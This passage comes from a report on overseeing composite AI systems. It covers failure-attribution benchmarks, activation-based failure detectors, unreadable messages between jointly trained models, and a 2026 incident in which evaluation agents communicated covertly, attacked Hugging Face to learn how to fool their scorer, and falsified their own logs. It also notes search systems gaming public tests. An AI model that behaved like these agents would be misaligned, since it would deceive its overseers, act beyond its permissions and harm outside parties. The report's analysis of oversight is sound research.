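Few tasks suit this approach so well. DeepMind's researchers, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), said AlphaEvolve can handle problems "whose solution can be described as an algorithm, and automatically verified", which excludes tasks such as explaining a drug's side effects to a patient. The final product also isn't always readable code. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. Engineers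 may be able to read AlphaEvolve's changes, but the improved system is still a neural network.

Readable code also doesn't reveal why a search succeeded. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. About 30 percent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On mathematical tasks, much of the late progress seems to have come from adjusting numbers rather than from new ideas. When the researchers used a standard tuning method to adjust only the constants in 15 programs from the middle of runs, 13 of the programs matched or beat the best result of their whole run.

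High scores could also mislead. On programming-contest problems, two of the four systems often found programs that did better on the public tests but worse on hidden ones. On one problem, one system's changes gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system's changes lost about as many despite raising its public score. Every program was readable and every public score was real, but the scores didn't measure what the user wanted.

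Pelleriti and colleagues could discover these things because the runs had left complete records, including every program and prompt. When they gave a model the prompts that had led to 36 improvements, it almost never wrote the same program again, but it typically recovered about three quarters of the score. They could not have run this kind of experiment on the search with only the final program.

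### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is the strictest kind of checked artifact. In a proof language such as Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks the whole proof without any information about the system that wrote it. The theorem would still be proved even if the system's explanation of its approach were completely false. This makes formal proofs especially attractive for work by systems that nobody fully trusts.

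Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard with general models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. People had to grade those proofs, and graders can miss a gap in a long argument.

Some results are easy to check without a proof language. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the comparable method known since 1969. Anyone can write out the 48 products and confirm that they combine into the right answer. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each candidate to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so that it would not accept a method that was only approximately correct.

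A checked proof may reveal little about how the system found it. Finished proofs, like human ones, usually leave out the failed attempts and the reason for trying a particular approach. This omission matters a lot to someone who wants to judge what the system will do on the next problem or learn a method from it, though not to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

The larger problem is that the formal statement may not mean what people intended, and the checker would still accept a valid proof of it. For example, whole-number subtraction in Lean stops at zero by default, so 2 − 5 equals 0. Someone could prove that subtracting one whole number from another never gives a negative result, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A statement can also include contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows.

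People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof began. That is manageable for six short problems whose meaning is already clear, but in research, working out what to ask may be much of the job. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. They were writing problems for a program search, not statements in Lean, but in both cases software can only check the task as written.

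Even so, formal proofs greatly reduce how much an overseer has to read. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but the overseer only needs to understand the statement being proved and the definitions it uses. Similarly, when a composite system queries a database, software guarantees that the result matches the query, so a person can concentrate on whether it was the right query.

### What keeps a message's meaning fixed

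In the trial example, the two models could have reversed their message without changing the score. The same is true of any jointly trained system. Let g be the component that sends a message and h the component that receives it. For an input x, the message is g(x) and the system's answer is h(g(x)). Now take any reversible code π, such as one that swaps the words "yes" and "no". Suppose the sender applies the code and the receiver decodes the message before using it. The answer becomes

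h(π⁻¹(π(g(x)))) = h(g(x))

Every answer and the final score are the same as before, but an overseer would misread every message. A reward based only on final answers therefore can't favour the readable version. Models that start out using English may keep using it for a while, but the reward won't correct them if they drift away from it.

Developers can give messages a stable meaning by not relying on this shared reward alone. They can train the parts separately or freeze one of them. In the translation experiment, freezing the first model kept its English intact. They can also give each part its own target, as Lee and colleagues did with pictures and Subramanian and colleagues did with the modules. How well this works depends on the target. For example, rewarding fluent English was not enough to keep the English accurate.

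The remaining option is to send the message to software that executes or checks it. A calculator, for example, is a receiver with public rules that training doesn't change. If a model starts using "+" for subtraction, the calculator still adds, the answer comes out wrong, and training pushes the model back. Using a frozen language model as the receiver has a similar effect but is a weaker safeguard, because training might lead the sender to use odd phrases that happen to push the frozen model towards the right answer.

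Any of these measures can keep a message's meaning from drifting, but they don't guarantee that the message explains the answer. In the digit experiment, extra information got through despite separate targets and no joint training. The message must therefore also have little room for anything beyond its stated content. The receiver must also have no other way of getting the answer, whether from the original question, as in factored decomposition, or from the image, as with the module that counted objects by itself.

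Developers often build teams of general models from off-the-shelf models that never trained together, so "0.05" in a message between them probably means 0.05. But in many of these teams, each model can answer without the others, so the messages may not show how the team reached its answer. A developer can test whether a message matters by swapping in a false number, but has to repeat the test on many questions and learns only how often messages matter.

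A simpler solution for the drug question is to replace the writing model with a fixed template that inserts the calculator's result into a sentence. The answer the patient receives would then always come from the calculator, but the system could no longer adapt its explanation to what she asked.

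## Finding the faulty step in a system's record

An overseer often starts with a failed run and a long record that may show why it failed. The drug chain has only four handovers to check, but a team of agents working on a research question can leave a record of hundreds of steps. One early mistake can make all the later steps look wrong.

### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step that caused a run to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if the run would have succeeded with that one action corrected, the earlier steps unchanged, and the later steps free to adjust. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they count the earliest as the cause.

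Suppose the extraction model in the drug chain copies the headache row by mistake. The sum and the final sentence will also be wrong, but only because they are based on the wrong figures. A correct table would have fixed both, so the extraction step is the cause.

Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the component that caused the failure. Step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact faulty step, which is harder because one component may act many times.

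Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 systems. The systems were teams of general models answering questions that required web searches and files. Three experts labelled the runs, which took them about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per run. They had to visit a website to judge whether an agent had overlooked a fact or the site had never contained it. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels.

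The researchers then asked language models to find the mistake by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. Averaged over the test conditions, the best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2 percent for identifying the faulty step. Reasoning models of the time, such as o1 and R1, were also too inaccurate to be useful.

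### What the record has to contain

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received, which can hide the cause of a failure. If the scaffold in the drug chain had cut off the passage just before the table of side effects, the extraction model would have returned nothing, and a reader who saw only the outputs would have blamed the model. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers can't reliably find the cause from the outputs alone in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases.

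Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete records, including every input, the tool logs, and a description of the system and its settings. A language model that could search these records identified the agent at fault in 65.9 percent of runs and the faulty step in 30.3 percent. The researchers then removed parts of the records.

| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
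|---|---|---|
| The complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the description and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and tool logs alone | 54% | 17% |

Re-running the system from a suspected step, to test whether a change would have helped, raised step accuracy only to 33.3 percent. These scores also assume that the model has the correct answer to the original task. Without it, step accuracy fell to 26.1 percent, or 27.6 percent with re-running. Ought's main concern was supervising work that nobody can check independently, and an overseer of such work would also lack the correct answer.

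The benchmark covers two teams of agents and a single agent that repairs software. Step accuracy was about 31 percent for each team and 30 percent for the single agent. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed, but it gives no sign that dividing work among general models makes a fault easier to find.

Human experts also disagreed about the causes. Chen and colleagues found that, before any discussion, the experts' agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable interpretations of the same run.

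The definition of a cause also varies between benchmarks. Suppose the drug chain had a checker to compare the table with the passage, and the checker missed the headache row. The extraction model caused the failure under the Who&When definition, but the checker caused it under TraceElephant's, because the run could still have recovered until the checker missed the row.

Ordinary software logs may leave out the information an overseer needs most. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 artificial failures in which one component chose the wrong record, later components correctly acted on that choice, and a final check found the result wrong. They gave five recent models either the complete log or versions with some fields removed. With the complete log, the models named the faulty step in 34 to 97 percent of cases. With only the generic fields that two common logging standards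 cover, they still detected nearly every failure but named the right step in at most 0.5 percent of cases. When only the entries that held each component's choice were removed, no model named the right step in any case.

Zhu and Pu also made pairs of runs with different faulty steps but identical visible records, so nobody could tell from the record which step was faulty. They told the models to say so when the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these records, Claude Opus 5 still named a single cause in 12.5 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so in every case. Asking the models to rule out other explanations first helped three of the five, but DeepSeek and Qwen still named a cause every time.

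High scores on artificial failures didn't carry over to real ones. On TraceElephant, the same five models named the right step in only 10 to 24 percent of runs. Zhu and Pu shortened long inputs for this test, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues.

### Higher scores since 2025

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate the source of an error from the steps that only pass it on. A model first works out how the task should go without access to the agents' intermediate steps, because those may agree with one another and still rest on the same mistake. It then marks suspicious steps in the record and classifies the links between them by whether a later step builds on an earlier error, corrects it or ignores it. The method discards steps whose effects never reach the final answer. For up to three of the remaining steps, the model judges whether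 correcting the step would have led to the right result.

Newer general models do about as well or better when simply asked to find the faulty step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them this way in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. For comparison, Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report the score of a rule that always names the same position without reading the record. The table gives step accuracy on the two parts of Who&When: short runs (9 steps on average) from teams assembled by a program, and long runs (29 on average) from a team designed by people.

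| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the first step (short runs) or the last (long runs) | 16% | 12% |
| Best results in Zhang and colleagues | 26% | 9% |
| FALAT | 46% | 29% |
| Best published scores in Naagarajan and Streif's comparison | 52% | 28% |
| Best new model, asked directly by Zheng and colleagues | 52% | 39% |

On the long runs, the best method of 2025 did worse than always blaming the last step. Later methods clearly beat both rules, so reading the record does help them. In the last row, GPT-5.6 Terra scored the 52 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 the 39 percent, but the test sets were small. The percentages imply 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 found the faulty step in 11 of the long runs. The benchmark's labels have been public since 2025, and newer models may have trained on them.

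*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar scores across all 126 short runs. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45 percent of them, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45 and 50 percent over repeated tests. A developer who used these models to choose where to look would start in the wrong place about half the time, even in runs of around nine steps.

Almost all of these records come from general models, working alone or in teams. A fixed pipeline of narrow components should be easier to diagnose, because a developer can test each part separately, as Ought did with its medical pipeline. But the benchmarks don't include a comparable test of such pipelines.

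### When the last step is nearly always the answer

Naagarajan and Streif's main results come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers. On three of their five groups of failed runs, a rule that always named the last step as the faulty one was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time. No other method they tried, including having GPT-4o read the runs, did as well on any of these three groups.

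The rule succeeds because of how the researchers had to label the failures. In most failures, the agent did nothing harmful but handed the customer to a human when it could still have finished the task. Such a run contains no wrong action to correct, so by convention the researchers labeled the point where the agent gave up, which was usually the end of the run.

To find out how many failures had a real decisive step, the researchers replayed the runs in software. After each change the agent made to the customer database, the software tested whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. The researchers counted the first change that made this impossible as the decisive step. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11 percent, had such a step. On these failures, always naming the last step did little better than guessing.

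Low scores on such runs may therefore reflect a disagreement about what counts as the decisive step. Mistral-Small-24B, another model that read the records, tended to look for an early root cause and agreed with the labels in 41 percent of one group of runs. When Naagarajan and Streif told it to count giving up as the decisive step, agreement rose to 85 percent, slightly below the last-step rule.

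The share of failures with a confirmed step varies widely. For one agent, it was 36 percent with airline customers and 2 percent with shop customers. For a different agent on a newer benchmark about telephone service, it was 87 percent. In a separate collection of 143 records, 81 percent had more than one labelled error. Many failed runs therefore have no single step that caused the failure, so a better record or a better reader could not identify one.

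Mathematics is different because the first wrong line in a solution is usually a matter of fact. Naagarajan and Streif made 30 comparisons across several benchmarks, each between a method and a position rule. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only six methods clearly beat the rule, and all six were models checking mathematical solutions. This fits the earlier success of rewarding individual steps in mathematics and DeepSeek's reported difficulty in defining a step elsewhere.

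### Looking for failure in activations

Someone has to notice that a run failed before anyone can look for the faulty step. An agent that gives up with a polite reply produces no error message. Naagarajan and Streif tested whether an agent's activations give a better warning of failure than its text.

Their detector learns what successful runs look like and measures how far a new run departs from them. For the agent's activations just before step t, it calculates

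z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d

Here h_t is the list of d activations, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each activation over successful runs. Suppose there were only four activations, and at one step they lay 1, 1, 3 and 1 standard deviations from their averages. The step's score would be √((1 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4) = √3, or about 1.7. A run's score is the highest score among its steps. The detector needs examples of successful runs but no labelled failures.

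The researchers compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The agent's activations | 0.787 |
| The number of steps | 0.716 |
| The length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| A text embedding, which turns the agent's words into numbers and measures their distance from those of successful runs | 0.551 |
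| The verdict of a language model that reads the run | 0.433 |

The activations evidently contained signs of failure that these two ways of reading the text missed, but neither method was strong. The judge, Mistral-Small-24B with a single prompt, called 99 percent of the runs failures, and scoring it by its confidence in that verdict gave results no better than guessing. The researchers cite a broader test on a newer version of the benchmark, in which no pairing of five judges with five prompts scored above 0.65. None of these tests used a frontier model with unlimited time to read the records.

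The text may also have lacked the information needed to judge whether a run succeeded. A run counted as a success if the customer database ended in the right state, and a successful run could end with the same polite handover as a failed one. An overseer who knows the right final state would do better to compare the database with it than to interpret the text or the activations.

The text embedding's score also depended on which model played the customer. With GPT-4o, the embedding scored 0.805, slightly above the activation detector's 0.781. With a local open model, the embedding fell to 0.547 while the activation detector rose to 0.810.

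All the main figures come from one benchmark and one agent, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs. The other models succeeded too rarely on τ-bench to give the detector enough successful runs to learn from. On arithmetic tasks with several models, activations did better than the text embedding in six of seven comparisons, though not always by a clear margin. The detector scored only 0.624 on runs in which no tool had returned an error.

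Even a detector with a good AUROC can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. If 50 runs in 1,000 fail and the detector flags 10 percent of the good ones, it catches about 32 failures and raises 95 false alarms. If only 10 fail, it catches about 6 and raises 99 false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the detector to decide which runs people read first.

The detector was also poor at locating the faulty step. The step it rated most unusual was the one labeled faulty in 12 to 53 percent of runs in the groups where the last-step rule did so well.

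Zheng and colleagues examined the activations of the model that reads the record rather than those of the agent that failed. They tested seven small open models on Who&When. For each, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations at the end of each step to estimate whether that step is the faulty one. Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in at most 14 percent of the short runs when asked directly, while a probe on its activations identified it in 48 percent. The researchers raised the model's own score to 30 percent by adjusting the parts of the network that produce the answer.

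Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' activations contain more information about the cause than their written answers do. Another explanation is that the probe learned some of this information during training, from labelled examples in the same benchmark. The model did not have those examples when it answered directly, and the labels follow patterns that a classifier can pick up. The paper doesn't compare its probes with a position rule. So far on this task, the best new models, reading only the text, have also scored higher than every probe of a weaker model's activations, with 52 percent against 48 on the short runs and 39 percent against 29 on the long ones.

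### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant every agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. The agents had become a composite system that nobody designed, much as Drexler had warned interacting services could. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

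In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two of the investigators worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

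The investigators relied heavily on tracing each message to the agents that wrote and read it. This let them identify the agent that started the main message board and another that handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They could also study the agents' motives. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A log of network connections would have shown the intrusion but not this reason for it. To check how much of the board's activity their transcripts covered, the investigators looked for the action that produced each of 100 random messages. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity.

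The record was hard to understand even though the investigators could read the words, because the agents used abbreviations and gave ordinary words special meanings. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The record was also far too long for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that a plainly malicious act was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also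 taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them.

In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had deliberately falsified the log of what it had done. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden changes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary published under the same title, adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A group that set out to mislead human investigators might have left a much less useful record.

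OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using such a board to move through the network. They decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The main board that METR studied appeared on 8 July.

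Staff therefore knew that agents were communicating when they shouldn't have been, though they may not have read the messages closely. The alert was clear enough for staff to trace its source, but the failure came in deciding how to respond. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found they had already been cancelled.

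Spotting a failure early from records alone is hard, even in much simpler settings. Zhao and colleagues tested how well various methods could predict failure from partial or complete records of runs. On programming tasks, a model that used only the amount of activity reached an AUROC of 0.794 after a quarter of the run, and adding information about how the steps depended on one another did not clearly improve the prediction. On customer-service tasks, no method reached 0.70, even with the whole run.

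OpenAI's agents gave much plainer signs than these. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later ran its automated review system on some of the runs and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Under the company's new rules, staff receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and work pauses automatically if nobody resolves it. Testing the system on runs already known to be bad doesn't show how often it would flag harmless ones. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation, so if the system wrongly flagged even 1 percent of them, staff would have hundreds of very long transcripts to review.

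## What readable messages cost in performance

An overseer can read the messages in a composite system only because each component turns its result into words, numbers or code for the next one. This design can reduce performance in two ways. First, dividing a task leaves each component with only part of what the system knows, and a message may leave out something that a later component needs. Second, writing and rereading text takes time, and a sentence may contain less information than the activations that produced it. Comparisons between composite systems and single models mostly measure the effect of dividing the work. To measure how much using text reduces performance, researchers have to keep the same components and replace their text messages with activations.

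### The data processing inequality

According to the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, nobody can learn more about a question from a summary of some data than from the data. If the extraction model in the drug chain passes on only "more patients coughed on the drug", no later component can recover the difference of 5 in 100. The theorem holds because anyone with the report could write the same summary and then do whatever the next component would do with it. The best possible answer from the report is therefore at least as good as the best possible answer from the summary.

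Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the theorem to teams of language models. They write Y for the correct answer, C for everything in a single model's context, and M for the messages that agents derive from C. The theorem then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C contains about Y. They conclude that a single model should do at least as well as a team with the same number of reasoning tokens, provided it makes perfect use of its context.

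Real models, however, overlook passages in the middle of long texts and get distracted by irrelevant ones. If the model effectively works from a damaged version of C, the theorem no longer determines whether the model or the team performs better, and a message that picks out the relevant lines may help.

The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to reach an answer. A file with 2,400 patient records contains the difference in cough rates, but a model that can't reliably count 2,400 records will do better with a message that gives the two totals. The theorem applies equally to unreadable messages, because activations computed from C can't contain more information about the answer than C does. It therefore supports keeping all the material in one place, but gives no reason to prefer activations to text.

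Developers also face limits on what they can get from a model by prompting it. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) study when several copies of one model can produce something that no prompt would get from a single copy. In their mathematical framework, a prompt controls the output only in broad terms, and the AI model can't produce every mixture of contents. They prove that combining outputs helps only if it does at least one of three things: it produces a result beyond any copy's ability, covers more kinds of content than the separate outputs did, or moves the result away from a limit that those outputs had reached. For instance, a developer who wants a reading list with a particular balance of topics might ask each copy for a list on one topic and then merge the lists. They illustrate each effect with OpenAI models on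 a toy task of this kind. Neither these gains nor orchestrators that outscore their own workers contradict the inequality, which concerns the best possible use of information.

### Equal budgets on multi-hop questions

Teams of models often look better than single models because they use more compute. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic, which builds multi-agent research systems, as attributing much of the apparent advantage to this, so they gave teams and single models the same cap on reasoning tokens. Their questions, from the FRAMES and MuSiQue collections, required linking several facts, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. They tested four models from 2025: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-weight Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

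In the team closest to a single model, a planner split the question into steps, a series of workers each handled one step and passed on a written result, and a final agent put the answer together. In the debate, two agents answered and criticised each other before a third decided. In the ensemble, several agents answered separately and a judge chose one answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and both collections.

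| Cap on reasoning tokens | Single model | Chain of workers | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The chain of workers stayed about 4 points behind the single model at the highest cap, which is similar to the loss when Anthropic had separate runs answer subquestions in 2023. Debate almost caught up, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at a cap of 5,000 tokens it scored higher, at 47.0 percent compared with 41.9 for the single model and 45.5 for a single model prompted to analyse the question first. The paper claims that a single model matches or beats every team above 100 tokens, but it counts systems as tied if their confidence intervals overlap, which is a lenient test.

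Teams clearly beat single models in two situations. One was at 100 tokens, where the models hardly reasoned at all. The other was when the context was badly corrupted, which the researchers tested with Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue. The chain did better than the single model when they masked 70 percent of the words or replaced them with random ones, but worse at 30 percent. The single model also did better when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is probably the more realistic kind of noise.

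On MuSiQue, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single model correctly answered 124 questions that the chain got wrong, and the chain correctly answered 72 that the single model got wrong. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and things. In 23 of its 124 losses, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. In the other 101, it never appeared. Most of the losses therefore don't seem to come from losing a correct answer in a handover. Tran and Kiela think the workers strayed too far from the question.

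The cap limited how much each side could reason, but neither had to use the whole allowance, and the single model generally used fewer tokens. The tests also excluded tools, so they don't cover cases where a narrow component can do something the model can't. More importantly for legibility, both sides reasoned in written tokens. The 4-point loss comes from dividing the work among general models, and a single model that reasons in readable text avoids it.

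### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of work and let the models use tools. They compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, covering web research, financial analysis, planning in a game, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every configuration had the same tools, task prompts and compute budget.

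They used a single agent and four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked alone and the system then combined their outputs. In centralised teams, a coordinator directed the other agents and checked their results. In decentralised teams, agents communicated directly with each other. Hybrid teams had a coordinator but also let the other agents communicate directly.

Compared with a single agent, teams scored anywhere from 80.8 percent higher, on financial analysis with a central coordinator, to 70.0 percent lower, on planning with independent agents. These are relative changes, so a score of 40 percent would become about 72 percent in the first case and 12 percent in the second. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. In the planning game, each move depends on the ones before it, and every kind of team did at least 39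 percent worse than the single agent. On web research, decentralised teams did 9.2 percent better.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent scored above about 45 percent. Kim and colleagues explain that there is then less room for improvement, but coordination still uses part of the budget. If the pattern holds, each stronger generation of models will leave fewer tasks on which using a team of general models is worthwhile. Tasks with many tools were also harder for teams, apparently because dividing the token budget left each agent with too few tokens to use the tools well.

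The 45 percent threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind these patterns explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance on data it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² of 0.373). The model was better at choosing between designs, and correctly predicted the best one for 87 percent of held-out configurations. Random guessing among five designs would be right 20 percent of the time, though always picking the most frequent winner would do better than that.

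All the agents were general models, so the results are weak evidence about pipelines of narrow components. A calculator or a search index doesn't use part of a token budget for reasoning or have to reconstruct the task from another agent's summary.

### How errors add up along a chain

Kim and colleagues also used the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of their work, to estimate how far mistakes spread. In independent teams, where nobody checked the agents' work before the system combined it, errors grew by a factor of 17.2. With a central coordinator, the factor was 4.4. A factor of 17.2 can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, since an agent that failed on 6 percent of tasks would then fail on more than 100 percent. Checking in one place removed about three quarters of the amplification, and this comparison matters more than either factor alone.

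Simple arithmetic shows why checks matter so much. Suppose a chain has five steps, each is right 95 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. The whole chain is right 0.95⁵ = 77 percent of the time. Now add a checker that catches and repairs four errors in five. The error rate at each step falls from 5 to 1 percent, and the chain is right 0.99⁵ = 95 percent of the time. In general, for n steps with an error rate e and a checker that repairs a share r of the errors, the chance of a correct result is

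(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

The benefit grows with the length of the chain.

| Steps | No checker | Checker repairs half of all errors | Checker repairs four in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% | 61% |

Four in five is probably optimistic for general models that read one another's work. In the failure-attribution tests, the best models found the faulty step in about half of short runs, even though they were told in advance that each run had failed. A checker can also introduce errors by changing correct steps. If it breaks 2 percent of the correct steps in the five-step chain, the best case falls from 95 to 86 percent.

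The formula assumes that errors are independent. Several copies of one model may misread the same table in the same way, and a checker built on that model may then approve the mistake. A calculator, or a rule that the patient counts must match the trial's total, fails in different ways from the language model, so a narrow component can be a better check even though it covers less.

The same arithmetic applies to a single model's chain of reasoning, but a single model can reconsider earlier steps as it goes. In Anthropic's test, an inserted mistake changed the answer far more often with separate subquestions than with ordinary chain of thought. Components that depend on their messages make a system easier to follow, but they also pass mistakes on more readily, so a developer who wants that dependence should plan for checks at the interfaces. Those checks are much easier to build if the messages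 are readable.

### Passing activations instead of text

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentMAS, a system that removes the text between agents and needs no further training. A language model normally turns its last-layer activations into a token before its next forward pass. A LatentMAS agent instead multiplies these activations by a fixed matrix that makes them resemble the model's usual input, then feeds the result back in. It repeats this up to 80 times.

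The agent then passes on its key-value cache. At each attention layer, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every position it has processed. The key determines how much later positions attend to that position, and the value contains the information they take from it. LatentMAS places the first agent's keys and values before the second agent's at every layer. The second agent can then attend to the first agent's work as if it were its own, and only the last agent writes text.

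The researchers calculate that one such step can be worth 236 to 471 tokens of text. They assume that activations combine d independent features, where d is the number of activations at each position, and that each feature is either present, absent or negated. One position can then be in 3ᵈ different states, while one token can take only V values, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The number of tokens needed to match one step is

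log(3ᵈ) / log V = d / log₃ V

Qwen3-4B has 2,560 activations at each position and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Since log₃ 152,000 is about 10.86, the ratio is 2,560 / 10.86 = 236. Qwen3-14B has twice as many activations, so its ratio is 471. The theorem omits the logarithm's base, but the published figures require base 3, which comes from assuming that each feature can take three values. If features could only be present or absent, the base would be 2 and the ratios would be 149 and 297.

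Either way, the calculation counts the states activations could take under these assumptions. It doesn't show that the receiving model can tell the states apart or that they help it answer.

The measured gains in accuracy were far smaller. Zou and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion weights on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. They used two setups, a chain of four agents (planner, critic, refiner and solver) and a team of subject experts with a summariser. The headline figure of up to 14.6 percent higher accuracy is the chain's average gain over a single model. The reported average gains over the same teams communicating in text are 2.8 percent for the chain and 4.6 percent for the experts.

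Even these figures may overstate the advantage over text. Across the 30 comparisons with text that the paper reports for each kind of team, the average gain is 1.4 percentage points for the chain and 0.9 for the experts. Text did as well or better in 15 of the 60 comparisons. With the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, for example, the text chain scored 99.1 percent on easy science questions, compared with 98.8 for activations, and both chains scored 53.3 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition. Such competition sets have only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the score by 3.3 points.

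The savings were much clearer. LatentMAS used 71 to 84 percent fewer output tokens than the text teams and ran about four times as fast. A company that pays for millions of runs might accept unreadable messages for these savings alone.

LatentMAS has agents both reason and communicate in activations, and another experiment in the paper helps separate the effects of these two changes. The table shows accuracy for the chain of Qwen3-8B agents.

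| Reasoning | Messages | School mathematics | Programming | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Text | Activations | 90.1% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Activations | Text | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| Activations | Activations | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

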